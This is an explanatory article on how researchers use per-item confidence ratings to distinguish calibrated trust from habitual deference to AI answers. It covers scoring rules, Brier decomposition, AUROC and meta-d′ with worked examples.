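# Using per-item confidence to tell calibrated trust from deference to AI outputs

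## Trust, reliance, deference and error monitoring

Per-item confidence is a rating, given for each question or decision, of how likely an answer is to be correct. Researchers who study how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) collect these ratings to learn whether a person accepts the AI's answers because she has judged how likely they are to be right, or accepts whatever appears on the screen. Her answers alone are seldom enough to tell.

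Suppose a student asks an AI chatbot how long 100 machines take to make 100 parts if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 parts. The chatbot answers 100 minutes, and the student submits that answer. The right answer is 5 minutes, because each machine takes 5 minutes to make one part and all 100 machines work at the same time.

She could have arrived at that answer in several ways. The chatbot may have been right on nearly everything she asked it that month, so that she had good reason to trust it and was unlucky. She may copy its answers out of habit, with no view about how often they are right. She may have worked through the reasoning and missed the mistake. Or she may have had 100 minutes in mind before she asked, since that is the tempting answer, in which case the chatbot did not change her answer. A researcher who sees only the submitted answer cannot tell which of these happened. The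 same is true when the answer is right. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence, or because interface cues encourage deference whatever the output's quality.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Studies of AI still take much of their vocabulary from older research on autopilots, navigation systems and industrial controllers. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of that research, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with a chatbot means letting the AI's output determine one's answer.

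Trust and reliance can differ because other factors intervene between them. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A student with a deadline may submit an answer she half distrusts, and a student who is confident in her algebra may ignore a chatbot she thinks is excellent. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, concludes that researchers can observe reliance directly, and that measures of attitude may fail to reflect it.

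Confidence is narrower than trust. *Trust vs. Confidence* (Adams, 2005), a short report for Canada's defence research agency, describes a confidence judgement as an estimate about one specific thing, drawn mainly from base rates and past results. Trust also takes in ideas about why the other party behaved as it did, and it arises only where there is risk, whereas confidence can arise when nothing is at stake. Estimating whether a colleague will reach a meeting on time is a matter of confidence, but waiting for a friend is a matter of trust when one's own evening is at stake.

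Adams adds that no arithmetical combination of confidence judgements amounts to a judgement of trust, so the average of a person's per-item ratings does not measure how much she trusts the AI. The gap between confidence and trust is probably smaller for chatbots than for friends, because a person's trust in a chatbot is likely to affect how she rates its answers.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, which leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Trust below that level is distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives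 a stricter, causal definition from the same literature, in which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, not if the two match by chance.

Capability, however, can mean the AI's overall record or its record on a particular kind of task. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that follows the strengths and weaknesses of a system's separate functions, and temporal specificity for trust that follows changes in capability from moment to moment. They also speak of resolution, by which they mean how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. (Research on confidence uses the same word for how well a person's ratings separate her correct answers from her incorrect ones.)

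In an invented example, three people use a chatbot that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It gets 48 of 50 plain sums right, but only 32 of 50 trickily worded puzzles like the one about the machines.

- Nora has learned its overall record and puts the chance of a right answer at 80% every time.
- Ines has noticed that it is weaker on puzzles. She puts the chance at 96% for sums and 64% for puzzles.
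- Ruth works through the steps of each answer, and her estimate falls on many of the particular answers that contain a mistake.

Nora's trust matches the AI's average accuracy exactly, but it is the same on the 80 right answers as on the 20 wrong ones. Ines's trust also matches the average, but her ratings are higher on the items the AI got right than on those it got wrong, averaging about 83% and 67% respectively. She does this by recognising the kind of question, without examining any of the answers. Only Ruth responds to the content of the individual answer.

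If Nora would get 60 of the 100 questions right by herself and cannot tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, following it every time is the best she can do, not a sign of carelessness. She scores 80 and submits all 20 of its errors. Ines can do more with what she has learned, such as saving her effort for the puzzles. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies the same ideas to lawyers, bases the decision about how much to verify on functional specificity, because a lawyer can match her checking to the task only if she knows where the tool is strong and weak.

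### Heuristic deference and error monitoring

Heuristic deference means accepting an output because the AI gave it, without weighing how likely it is to be right. The student who copies answers out of habit does this. Over 100 questions she submits exactly what Nora submits, and the difference between them would appear only if the chatbot changed. If a new version got half its answers wrong, Nora would lower her estimate once she learned of it and might stop following the chatbot, while the habitual user would carry on. The usual test for appropriate trust follows roughly this logic. As *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes it, researchers manipulate a tool's trustworthiness and measure how far people rely on it.

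Error monitoring is examining a particular AI output in a way that makes rejection more likely when the output is wrong. Someone who rereads every answer but rejects right and wrong ones equally often is not monitoring errors, despite the effort. Error monitoring is a tendency that shows over many items, so the student who worked through the machine puzzle and missed the mistake may still be a good monitor who failed once.

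A person may neither defer nor monitor. Nora, for example, weighs the chance that the chatbot is right and then accepts its answer without checking further. One person may also defer on a dull item and check the next.

Automation bias is an older term that overlaps with these. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) summarises it as the tendency to give automated suggestions too much weight, sometimes against contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It produces errors of commission (acting on bad advice) and omission (missing a problem that the aid did not flag). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

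Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a notebook or a calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. Ren notes that offloading does not by itself imply poor monitoring, since a person can hand over a calculation and still check the result. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reserve the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

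### Four outcomes

When researchers know whether the AI was right on an item, they can sort the person's response into one of four cells, based on whether the AI was right and whether the person followed or overrode it. A person follows the AI by giving its answer as their own, and overrides it by giving a different answer after seeing the AI's.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
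|---|---|---|
| **AI-right item** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **AI-wrong item** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

A correct rejection guarantees a correct answer only when the question has two options. On an open-ended question, a student who rejects "100 minutes" may still write "20 minutes", which is also wrong.

*From Process to Evidence* measures appropriate reliance with two rates from the table: how often a person accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output. Nora scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A person who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow or override the AI would score about 50% on each. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the overall rate of agreement with the AI would not show this.

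Researchers do not agree on when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three definitions in use. Under the first, people rely too much when they accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. Nora does, because she accepts every suggestion from a system that is 80% accurate. Under the second, people rely too much when they accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones. The third and strictest makes the same comparison, but counts incorrect suggestions only when the person would have been right unaided, and correct ones only when she would have been wrong. Nora does not rely too much under either of these, because she accepts correct and incorrect suggestions equally often. The first definition seems hard to defend in her case, since accepting every suggestion earns her the highest score.

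"Overreliance" in the table therefore names only an outcome, whatever state of mind produced it. All of the student's possible histories fall in the same cell, including the one in which she would have answered 100 minutes without the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, makes the related point that agreement with the AI does not show how its advice influenced the user. One remedy is to have people answer alone before they see the AI's output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to score reliance. It counts only the cases in which only the person's first decision or only the AI's advice was correct, and excludes the others because the person may have agreed from her own judgement.

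### From questionnaires to ratings on each item

Researchers have traditionally studied what lies behind reliance by asking people how much they trust the system, usually in a questionnaire. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) observes that much empirical work still measures trust as one global self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and what the system can do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people judge 15 cases with help from a simulated AI that was wrong on four of them, and gave them a trust questionnaire after the last case. Reported trust correlated only weakly with how people had behaved.

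Part of the trouble is that trust ratings and accuracy are measured in different units. An average of 5 on a seven-point trust scale cannot be judged too high or too low for a system that is right 73% of the time, because there is no way to convert points into percentages. Questionnaires can show whether people trust a better system more than a worse one, but Spillner and colleagues note that calibration is difficult to evaluate with a single system whose accuracy stays the same.

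It can also be unclear what a global rating refers to. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, distinguishes trust in a certain decision, in a type of interaction, in a type of AI and in AI generally, and recommends measuring trust repeatedly over several interactions. Drawing on studies of trust between people, Lee and See found no reliable relationship between global and specific trust. Answers to questions asked afterwards also depend on what people noticed at the time, and according to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), workers may not notice that they are offloading.

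Asking people to estimate their own score at the end of the task solves the problem of units, because "I think I got 11 of the 15 right" can be compared directly with the true score. This estimate is a form of global confidence, meaning one rating or estimate for a whole task, so it doesn't show which answers the person was more or less sure of. Suppose Nora and Ruth both take a test of 15 two-option questions and follow the AI's answer on every one, and the AI is wrong four times. Nora is 73% sure of every answer. Ruth is 80% sure of the eleven right answers and 55% sure of the four wrong ones. Both expect a score of 11, which is correct. Ruth's estimate would still be 11 if she were 55% sure of four of the right answers and 80% sure of all the others, including the wrong ones.

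Ratings on each item preserve information that is lost in the total. Ren, for example, asked students to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with their first answer to each task and again with their final one. A researcher can compare each rating with whether the AI was correct on that question and whether the person followed or overrode it. This comparison can distinguish Ruth, who submitted four wrong answers and doubted only those four, from Nora, who doubted them no more than the rest.

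## How confidence is asked for on each item

### Which answer the rating is about

On each item a person can rate her first answer, the AI's answer or her final answer. Suppose Tom has to name the year in which builders finished the Eiffel Tower. He answers 1887 and puts the chance that he is right at 40%. A chatbot then answers 1889, and he puts the chance that this is right at 85%. He submits 1889 and rates his final answer at 80%. (The right year is 1889. Work on the tower began in 1887.)

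Tom gave his own answer, 1887, 40% and the chatbot's answer 85%, so switching made sense by his own estimate. If he had given the chatbot's answer only 10% and submitted it anyway, he would probably have been following it against his own judgement. We couldn't be certain, because he never rated 1887 a second time and might have lost confidence in it too.

Tom was 40% confident in 1887, the answer he would have submitted alone, and 80% confident in the chatbot's year, which he submitted instead. Only one year can be right, so his confidence in 1887 must have fallen to 20% or less. If the chatbot had also said 1887, the same two numbers would mean that its agreement had made him surer of his original answer. Researchers who average the change in confidence over all items mix these two cases.

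Tom's 85% rating of the AI's answer and 80% rating of his final answer both estimate the chance that 1889 is right, so they can differ only because he had second thoughts or rated imprecisely. When a person follows the AI, rating the final answer therefore adds little information beyond rating the AI's answer. It adds more when the person overrides the AI. If Tom had kept 1887 and rated it at 60% right after rating 1889 at 85%, the two ratings would contradict each other, and he may have misunderstood one of the questions.

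Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, collected the first two of Tom's three ratings. They recruited 600 people online to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and analysed the answers of 455. For each decision, participants picked one of four or five options and rated their confidence in the choice from 0 to 100. They then saw written advice from an AI and, in a single step, kept or changed their choice and rated their confidence in the AI's recommendation on the same scale. One group saw only "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions, where the AI abstained, while the other group got advice every time. Participants never learned whether any answer was right.

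The effect of abstention depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% who considered themselves most expert, people in the abstention group accepted the AI's advice on 53.3% of the last two decisions, against 38.2% in the group that always got advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%. Advice may seem more valuable when it is scarce. If so, abstention should have raised the self-described experts' ratings of the recommendations more than other people's. The estimated difference was 2.8 points out of 100, well within what chance could produce. Abstention did not noticeably change the self-described experts' ratings of their own first choices either. Ratings of the final answer alone could not have separated a change in how people rated the advice from a change in how they rated their own first choices.

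The AI's advice was always right, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have doubted bad advice. On the last two decisions, people's confidence in the AI's recommendations averaged about 70, although all of them were right. Their confidence in their own first choices averaged about 53, and 62% of those were right.

These figures are hard to read as percentages, however, because two options on every decision counted as correct. A participant could reasonably give 60 to her own choice and 70 to a different choice by the AI, even though the two figures total more than 100, which would be inconsistent if only one option could be correct. She might also have taken "confidence" to mean the chance that an option was the best. Asking for "the chance that this answer is correct" would have removed some of the ambiguity.

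### When the person gives the rating

People can rate their confidence in an unaided answer only if they give that answer before seeing the AI's output. Two-step designs also collect an answer before showing the output, in order to test reliance.

She can also rate the AI before she sees its output. That rating can reflect the AI's overall record or the kind of question, as Ines's estimates did for sums and puzzles. It can therefore reveal calibrated trust, but not error monitoring, because she has no output to examine yet.

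The first experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) had 200 people each plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, with the option to ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. Before and after each event, they gave two ratings from 1 to 7, one for their confidence in planning it and one for their confidence in the AI's information. They asked for the AI's plan on 81% of events. People who were more confident in the AI asked more often, and people who were more confident in themselves asked less often. Those who asked for the plan gained confidence in the AI, while those who declined gained more confidence in themselves.

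That could mean that planning alone builds self-confidence, or that people who decline help differ from those who accept it. To find out, Colombatto and colleagues ran a second experiment with 300 people and randomly assigned who would get advice. The advice came on the second and third events only, and everyone planned the first and fourth alone.

Confidence in the AI rose again among those who got advice, so seeing advice seems to raise confidence whether or not people chose to see it. The comparison is not exact, though, because people who got no advice had no output to judge and were asked to give their "best guess imagining" they had used the AI.

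The result for self-confidence differed from the first experiment's. On average, the two groups ended equally confident in themselves, so the earlier advantage of those who declined advice probably came from who they were or from the act of declining. The groups differed in how closely people's confidence afterwards followed their confidence beforehand. The slope was 0.79 without advice and 0.68 with it, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice boosts self-confidence. Because the averages were equal, the slopes fit a narrower reading, in which people who began unsure ended slightly surer than they would have without advice, and people who began confident ended slightly less sure. The advice had no detectable effect on either group's self-confidence on the fourth event.

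People should rate their confidence in an answer before they learn the right one, because afterwards they can't report how sure they were without hindsight. In *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 128 participants predicted from short profiles whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence in each prediction before seeing whether they were right.

Even well-timed feedback can affect the ratings that follow. Cau and Spano also labelled each prediction, and they called a confident prediction that turned out wrong "over-confident". But a perfectly calibrated person who reports 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five, so she would regularly receive this label and might start to lower her ratings. Researchers who want to know how people rate the AI's answers in ordinary use, where feedback is often missing or late, may do better to give no feedback,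 as Wolczynski and colleagues did.

### The scale

A rating from 0 to 100 can stand for the percentage chance that an answer is right, so a researcher can compare it directly with the percentage of answers that were right. Seven-point ratings like those of Colombatto and colleagues don't allow this comparison, for the same reason that trust questionnaires don't, but they can still show that a person was surer of one item than of another. The planning experiments had the further problem that people rated how confident they were "in planning this event", and a plan for a dinner party is not simply right or wrong.

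For questions with two options, researchers can use a half-range scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who thinks her answer has less than a 50% chance of being right should pick the other one, so she doesn't need the lower half of a full scale. Leaving it out also stops people from entering 0 when they mean that they are guessing. The half-range scale doesn't suit ratings of the AI's answer, because a person who thinks the AI is probably wrong needs to be able to enter 20%. It also doesn't suit questions with more than two options. With five options, a pure guess is right 20% of the time, and a person may be only 30% confident in her best answer.

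Verbal scales let people answer without working out a number, but "fairly sure" may mean 60% to one person and 85% to another. A slider with words only at its ends has a similar drawback. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, used such a slider, running from "Guessing" to "Certainly correct", in a task with two options. Guesses in such a task are right half the time, so "Guessing" corresponds to 50%, and a mark 65% of the way along does not mean a 65% chance of being right. It would mean about 83% if people treated the slider as running evenly from 50% to 100%, but they may not have done so.

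### Rewards for truthful ratings

People may exaggerate their confidence to look competent, or pick a number without much thought. One remedy is to pay them for accurate ratings, but the wrong formula encourages exaggeration. Suppose a participant earns her rating in points when her answer is right, and 100 minus her rating when it is wrong. If she believes she has an 80% chance of being right, an honest rating of 80 earns her 68 points on average, while a rating of 100 earns her 80.

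The quadratic scoring rule avoids this. Write the rating as a proportion *r*, and let *x* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

100 × [1 − (*x* − *r*)²].

The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the rating and the outcome, so confident errors cost far more than cautious ones. Here are the rewards for someone who believes that she has an 80% chance of being right:

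| Rating she reports | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward she can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | **84** |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Whatever she believes, she maximizes her expected reward by reporting it honestly. If she believes that her chance of being right is *p* and reports *r*, her expected reward is 100 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]. She controls only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers her expected reward otherwise.

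The rule also rewards people for distinguishing answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. Nora, who rated all the chatbot's answers at 80%, would earn 84 points per question, while Ines, who gave 96% to sums and 64% to puzzles, would earn about 86.6.

Cau and Spano used a different incentive. They paid participants £1.35, plus a £1 bonus if their calibration error was below 0.05. To compute the error, they sorted each person's ratings into five bands, found the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by the number of ratings in it. Participants got about 60% of the predictions right. Someone who expected this could rate every prediction at 60%. If she got 12 of the 20 right, her error would be zero and she would collect the bonus, even though her ratings wouldn't show which predictions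 were less likely to be right.

The quadratic rule has its own weaknesses. It penalizes small departures from honesty only slightly, so a rating 10 points too high lowers the expected reward by one point out of 100. People who dislike risk may shade their ratings towards 50%, where the reward is certain. A participant could also submit an answer she knows is absurd, rate it at 0% and collect the full 100 points. Awarding at least another 100 points for each correct answer removes that incentive. The rule also requires a right answer to score against. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to write plans and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, which rewards good planning but gives participants no reason to rate their confidence honestly.

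### Habits that distort ratings

Some people use only a few favourite points on the scale. Rounding to the nearest ten does little harm, but if Tom only reports 50% or 100%, he will give 100% to answers he thinks are 80% likely to be right, and he will look overconfident. A rating of 50% is especially ambiguous, since it can mean an even chance or no opinion. Using only a few points also produces ties between items, even when the person felt more confident about one than another. A researcher can spot the habit by plotting each person's ratings, but cannot recover the lost differences.

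Inattentive people pose a different problem, which Sarna and colleagues measured in a task without AI. In each of 300 trials, their 195 participants saw two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds, chose the one with more dots and marked their confidence on the slider. They then filled in questionnaires with four catch items, including one about rearranging the furniture for the arrival of magical beans. Anyone who agreed with that item was probably not reading.

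Sarna and colleagues classed 50 people as inattentive. These people reported more confidence, marking the slider 65% of the way along on average, compared with 54% for attentive participants. Part of this gap may have been justified. The program made the task easier for people who did badly, so inattentive participants faced easier comparisons on average.

The experiment also tested for acquiescence, a tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the question. Participants rated 14 neutral statements, including one about how many breeds of cat there are. Those who agreed more with these statements also reported more confidence in their choices about the dots (a correlation of 0.30).

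Acquiescence and inattention can both be mistaken for deference to an AI. Someone who clicks through the task, accepts every output and marks high confidence looks as if she has misplaced faith in the AI, though she might have marked the same confidence with no AI present. Comparing each person's ratings with one another corrects for acquiescence, because someone who adds ten points to every rating still gives lower ratings to the outputs she doubts, unless she reaches the top of the scale. Inattention remains a problem. A participant who isn't reading fails to check the AI, but researchers can learn little from this about how she would treat an answer she needed.

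A study needs several catch items to identify most inattentive participants. A single item identified 11.2% of participants as inattentive and all four together identified 24.2%, while Sarna and colleagues estimate the true share was about 28%. Colombatto and colleagues relied mainly on one attention question at the end, so some inattentive people probably remained in their data.

### Whether asking for a rating prompts checking

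Asking habitual users to state the chance that a chatbot is right may make them examine its answer more closely than they would outside the study. Psychologists call this kind of effect reactivity. It matters more here than in most research on confidence because the researcher wants to know whether people check answers unprompted.

To test directly whether giving confidence ratings changes how people rely on the AI, researchers would let a random half of the participants answer without ratings, then compare how often each half follows the AI on items it gets wrong. Colombatto and colleagues, like Cau and Spano, had every participant give ratings, so their results are only indirect evidence.

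In the planning experiments, Colombatto and colleagues secretly removed important steps from the AI's plans. In the first experiment, 15% of the plans people wrote with advice contained the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans they wrote without advice. In the second, people who got advice included 18% of the missing steps, and people who got none included 25%. Everyone rated their confidence in the AI's information before writing each plan. The ratings did not make people check thoroughly, although people who gave no ratings might have checked even less.

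In a second experiment, Cau and Spano asked 159 people for confidence ratings and also gave them feedback on their accuracy and confidence over 20 predictions. The participants then made 20 more predictions, some with an AI's help and some without. Those who worked alone became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Those with the AI's help improved, but Cau and Spano attribute this to excessive agreement with the AI rather than critical assessment of its advice. This is weak evidence against a large effect of ratings on scrutiny, since even ratings combined with feedback did not produce much of it. A small effect remains possible. The risk is probably greatest when a person rates the AI's answer before settling on her own, because she can still act on any doubt the question raises.

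## Scoring confidence against accuracy

Researchers can use confidence ratings to check whether a person's confidence is too high or too low overall, and whether it is higher on her right answers than on her wrong ones. A person can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so a single score is rarely enough.

Suppose Tom answers ten general-knowledge questions without help and rates the chance that each answer is right. He gets six of the ten right:

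| Tom's rating | Answers with this rating | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

### The average gap and the calibration curve

Tom's ratings average 78% and he got 60% right, so he was overconfident by 18 percentage points. This gap is easy to compute and explain, but opposite errors cancel out. Someone who rated five answers at 90% and five at 30%, and got three right in each group, would have a gap of zero, although both ratings were 30 points off.

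A calibration curve avoids this by plotting the share of right answers at each level of confidence. If a person is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. All three of Tom's points lie below it, which means he was overconfident at each level. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide to these scores, describes overconfidence as a typical finding.

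The last of Tom's points should not count for much. He rated only one answer at 50%, so that point had to miss the diagonal by 50 percentage points whether the answer was right or wrong. The same problem affects real experiments. Each of Cau and Spano's five bands held only about four ratings per person, so luck probably accounts for a good part of each person's calibration error. Pooling many people's ratings gives a smoother curve, but it lets some people's overconfidence cancel out other people's underconfidence.

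### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average penalty under the quadratic scoring rule. With *r* and *x* again standing for the rating and the outcome, it is

Brier score = average of (*r* − *x*)².

A lower score is better. Tom's four right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, and the wrong one adds 0.81. His two right answers at 70% add 0.09 each, and the two wrong ones add 0.49 each. His wrong answer at 50% adds 0.25. The total for the ten answers is 2.26, so his score is 0.226. He would have earned an average of 77.4 points per question under that rule.

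The score splits into three parts. Let *N* be the number of answers and *a* the overall share right. For each level of confidence *j*, let *n*ⱼ be the number of answers, *r*ⱼ the rating and *a*ⱼ the share right. Then

- uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)
- reliability = (1/*N*) × sum of *n*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) × sum of *n*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − *a*)²

and the Brier score equals uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

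Reliability, which Fleming and Lau call calibration, measures how far the points of the calibration curve lie from the diagonal, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies across confidence levels, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers and is greatest when that share is half.

Tom's uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, his reliability is 0.046 and his resolution is 0.060, so his score is again 0.24 + 0.046 − 0.060 = 0.226. More than half of the reliability penalty comes from the single answer he rated at 50%.

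If Tom had rated every answer at 60%, his reliability would have been zero, the best possible score, because 60% of the answers were right. His resolution would also have been zero, because a constant rating cannot separate one answer from another. His Brier score would have been 0.24, slightly worse than he got with his actual ratings, which were overconfident but somewhat informative. Nora's constant 80% likewise gives her perfect calibration and no resolution.

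Her Brier score is nevertheless 0.16, much better than Tom's, because more of her answers are right. The undivided score can therefore mislead researchers studying AI assistance. When a chatbot raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the uncertainty component falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the Brier score can improve by that amount even if users cannot tell which answers are wrong.

### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Tom's six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 14 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the ratings are equal in 8. His AUROC is therefore (14 + 4)/24 = 0.75. If he had given every answer the same rating, every pair would be tied and his AUROC would be 0.5, the same as expected from random ratings.

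The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, Fleming and Lau treat each level of confidence in turn as the border between "high" and "low". With the border at 90%, Tom was highly confident in 67% of his right answers and 25% of his wrong ones. With the border at 70%, the figures are 100% and 75%. Plotting the first figure of each pair against the second and joining the points gives a curve with an area of 0.75 beneath it.

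Machine-learning papers often use AUROC to measure how well a system separates two kinds of case, such as healthy and diseased tissue. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that the AUROC of confidence instead measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones, whatever the decisions were about.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If Tom lowered every rating by 18 points, his average gap would be zero and his AUROC would still be 0.75. Fleming and Lau give a more extreme example, a person who is right 60% of the time and rates all her right answers at 90% and all her wrong ones at 80%. Her AUROC is a perfect 1, yet her Brier score of 0.262 is worse than the 0.24 she would get by rating everything at 60%. By their formula, her resolution is already at its maximum, because every answer she rated at 90% was right and every answer she rated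 at 80% was wrong. Spreading her ratings further apart would therefore improve her calibration, not her resolution as they claim.

AUROC is undefined for a person who got everything right or everything wrong, since it compares confidence between right and wrong answers. On a short test, this can exclude many people from the analysis. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which compared five groups on a six-question test, had to leave out 64 of the 146 people in the group without AI and 63 of the 137 in the group that had only an AI assistant. The remaining people in those two groups had average AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.70, and the five groups did not differ reliably. The exclusions are also not random, because if an AI's help lets more people answer everything correctly, the comparison leaves out the people it helped most.

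### Predicting correctness with a mixed logistic model

Researchers can also analyse all the answers of all participants together, in a model that predicts from each rating whether the answer was right. A common form is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × (rating/10) + person + question.

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is right and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The "person" term allows some people to be more accurate than others, and the "question" term allows some questions to be easier. The model is called mixed because it combines these varying terms with the effects *a* and *b*, which are the same for everyone.

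The result usually appears as an odds ratio per ten points of confidence, which is *e* raised to the power *b*. An odds ratio of 1.5 means each extra ten points multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5. If answers rated 60% are right 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), those rated 70% have odds of 2.25, or a 69% chance of being right, and those rated 80% have a 77% chance. The probability of being right therefore rises by a smaller factor than the odds. An odds ratio of 1 means the ratings carry no information about correctness.

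No single odds ratio corresponds to perfect calibration. For a perfectly calibrated person, the odds of being correct rise from 1 to 1.5 between ratings of 50% and 60%, but from 4 to 9 between 80% and 90%. The odds ratio also depends on how widely people spread their ratings. If everyone halved the distances between their ratings, an odds ratio of 1.5 would become 2.25, while AUROC would not change.

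The model can keep people who got every answer right, although they add little information about *b*. It can also mix up people's tendency to be right more often on answers they are surer of with the tendency of confident people to be more accurate than unconfident ones. Only the first concerns a person's ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. To isolate it, researchers can subtract each person's average confidence rating from each of her ratings and include the average as a separate predictor.

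Including a term for each question can hide a link between confidence and accuracy when an AI gives everyone the same answers. If every participant always follows the AI, they all get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. The question terms then fully explain correctness and leave nothing for confidence to predict, even if everyone doubted every wrong answer and no right ones.

### Meta-d′

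AUROC tends to be higher when a task is easier. Fleming and Lau explain why with the example of someone guessing between two options. Half her answers are right by luck, so she has no way to tell which ones. Two people who score 65% and 90% may therefore get different AUROCs even if they are equally good at judging what they know.

Maniscalco and Lau proposed a correction for this in 2012, based on signal detection theory. In a task where people see a grid of X's and O's and say which letter is more common, the theory assumes that each grid gives the viewer some evidence for X or for O, mixed with random noise. The viewer chooses the letter that the evidence favors, with confidence that depends on how strong the evidence is.

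Her sensitivity on the task is *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(share of X grids she calls X) − *z*(share of O grids she calls X),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If she calls 69% of X grids and 31% of O grids X, the two positions are about 0.5 and −0.5, and *d*′ is 1.

If a person used all her evidence perfectly when rating her confidence, *d*′ would determine how well her ratings could separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that a perfect rater would have needed to produce the ratings she gave. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ is often called metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that her ratings are as informative as her evidence allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the rating.

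Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested this ratio and 16 other measures on six large sets of existing data, all from two-choice visual tasks. The ratio largely did what it was meant to do. Between the hardest and easiest versions of a task, AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, while the ratio fell by only 0.2. The ratio was less successful in other respects:

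- It rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to make people look more confident. So did AUROC, which Fleming and Lau had described as free of such bias.
- It becomes unstable when *d*′ is close to zero, because it divides by *d*′. Rahnev advises using tasks on which people score above about 69%.
- It varied a great deal from day to day. Even with 400 answers per person each day, the agreement between one day's values and another's was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect.
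- Combining easy and hard items can inflate it, so a value above or below 1 does not by itself show that the rater gained or lost information.

The most pressing problem for research on AI assistance is that studies collect too few answers from each person. Rahnev split people's answers into odd and even trials and compared the scores from each half. Across the 17 measures, the average correlation was 0.86 with 100 answers but only 0.42 with 50. He recommends at least 100 answers per person, and 400 for comparing individuals. Most of the experiments described so far that scored people's decisions collected between 8 and 20 answers per person. Studies of that size can be used to compare the averages of large groups, but they are of little use for judging whether a particular participant has good resolution.

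### When the answer is the AI's

Meta-*d*′ assumes that the same person produces both the answer and the confidence rating, using the same evidence. This is reasonable when someone judges a grid of letters by herself. But when she submits an AI's answer, the AI may have used information she never considered, and she may base her rating on the AI's reputation or on how familiar the question looks.

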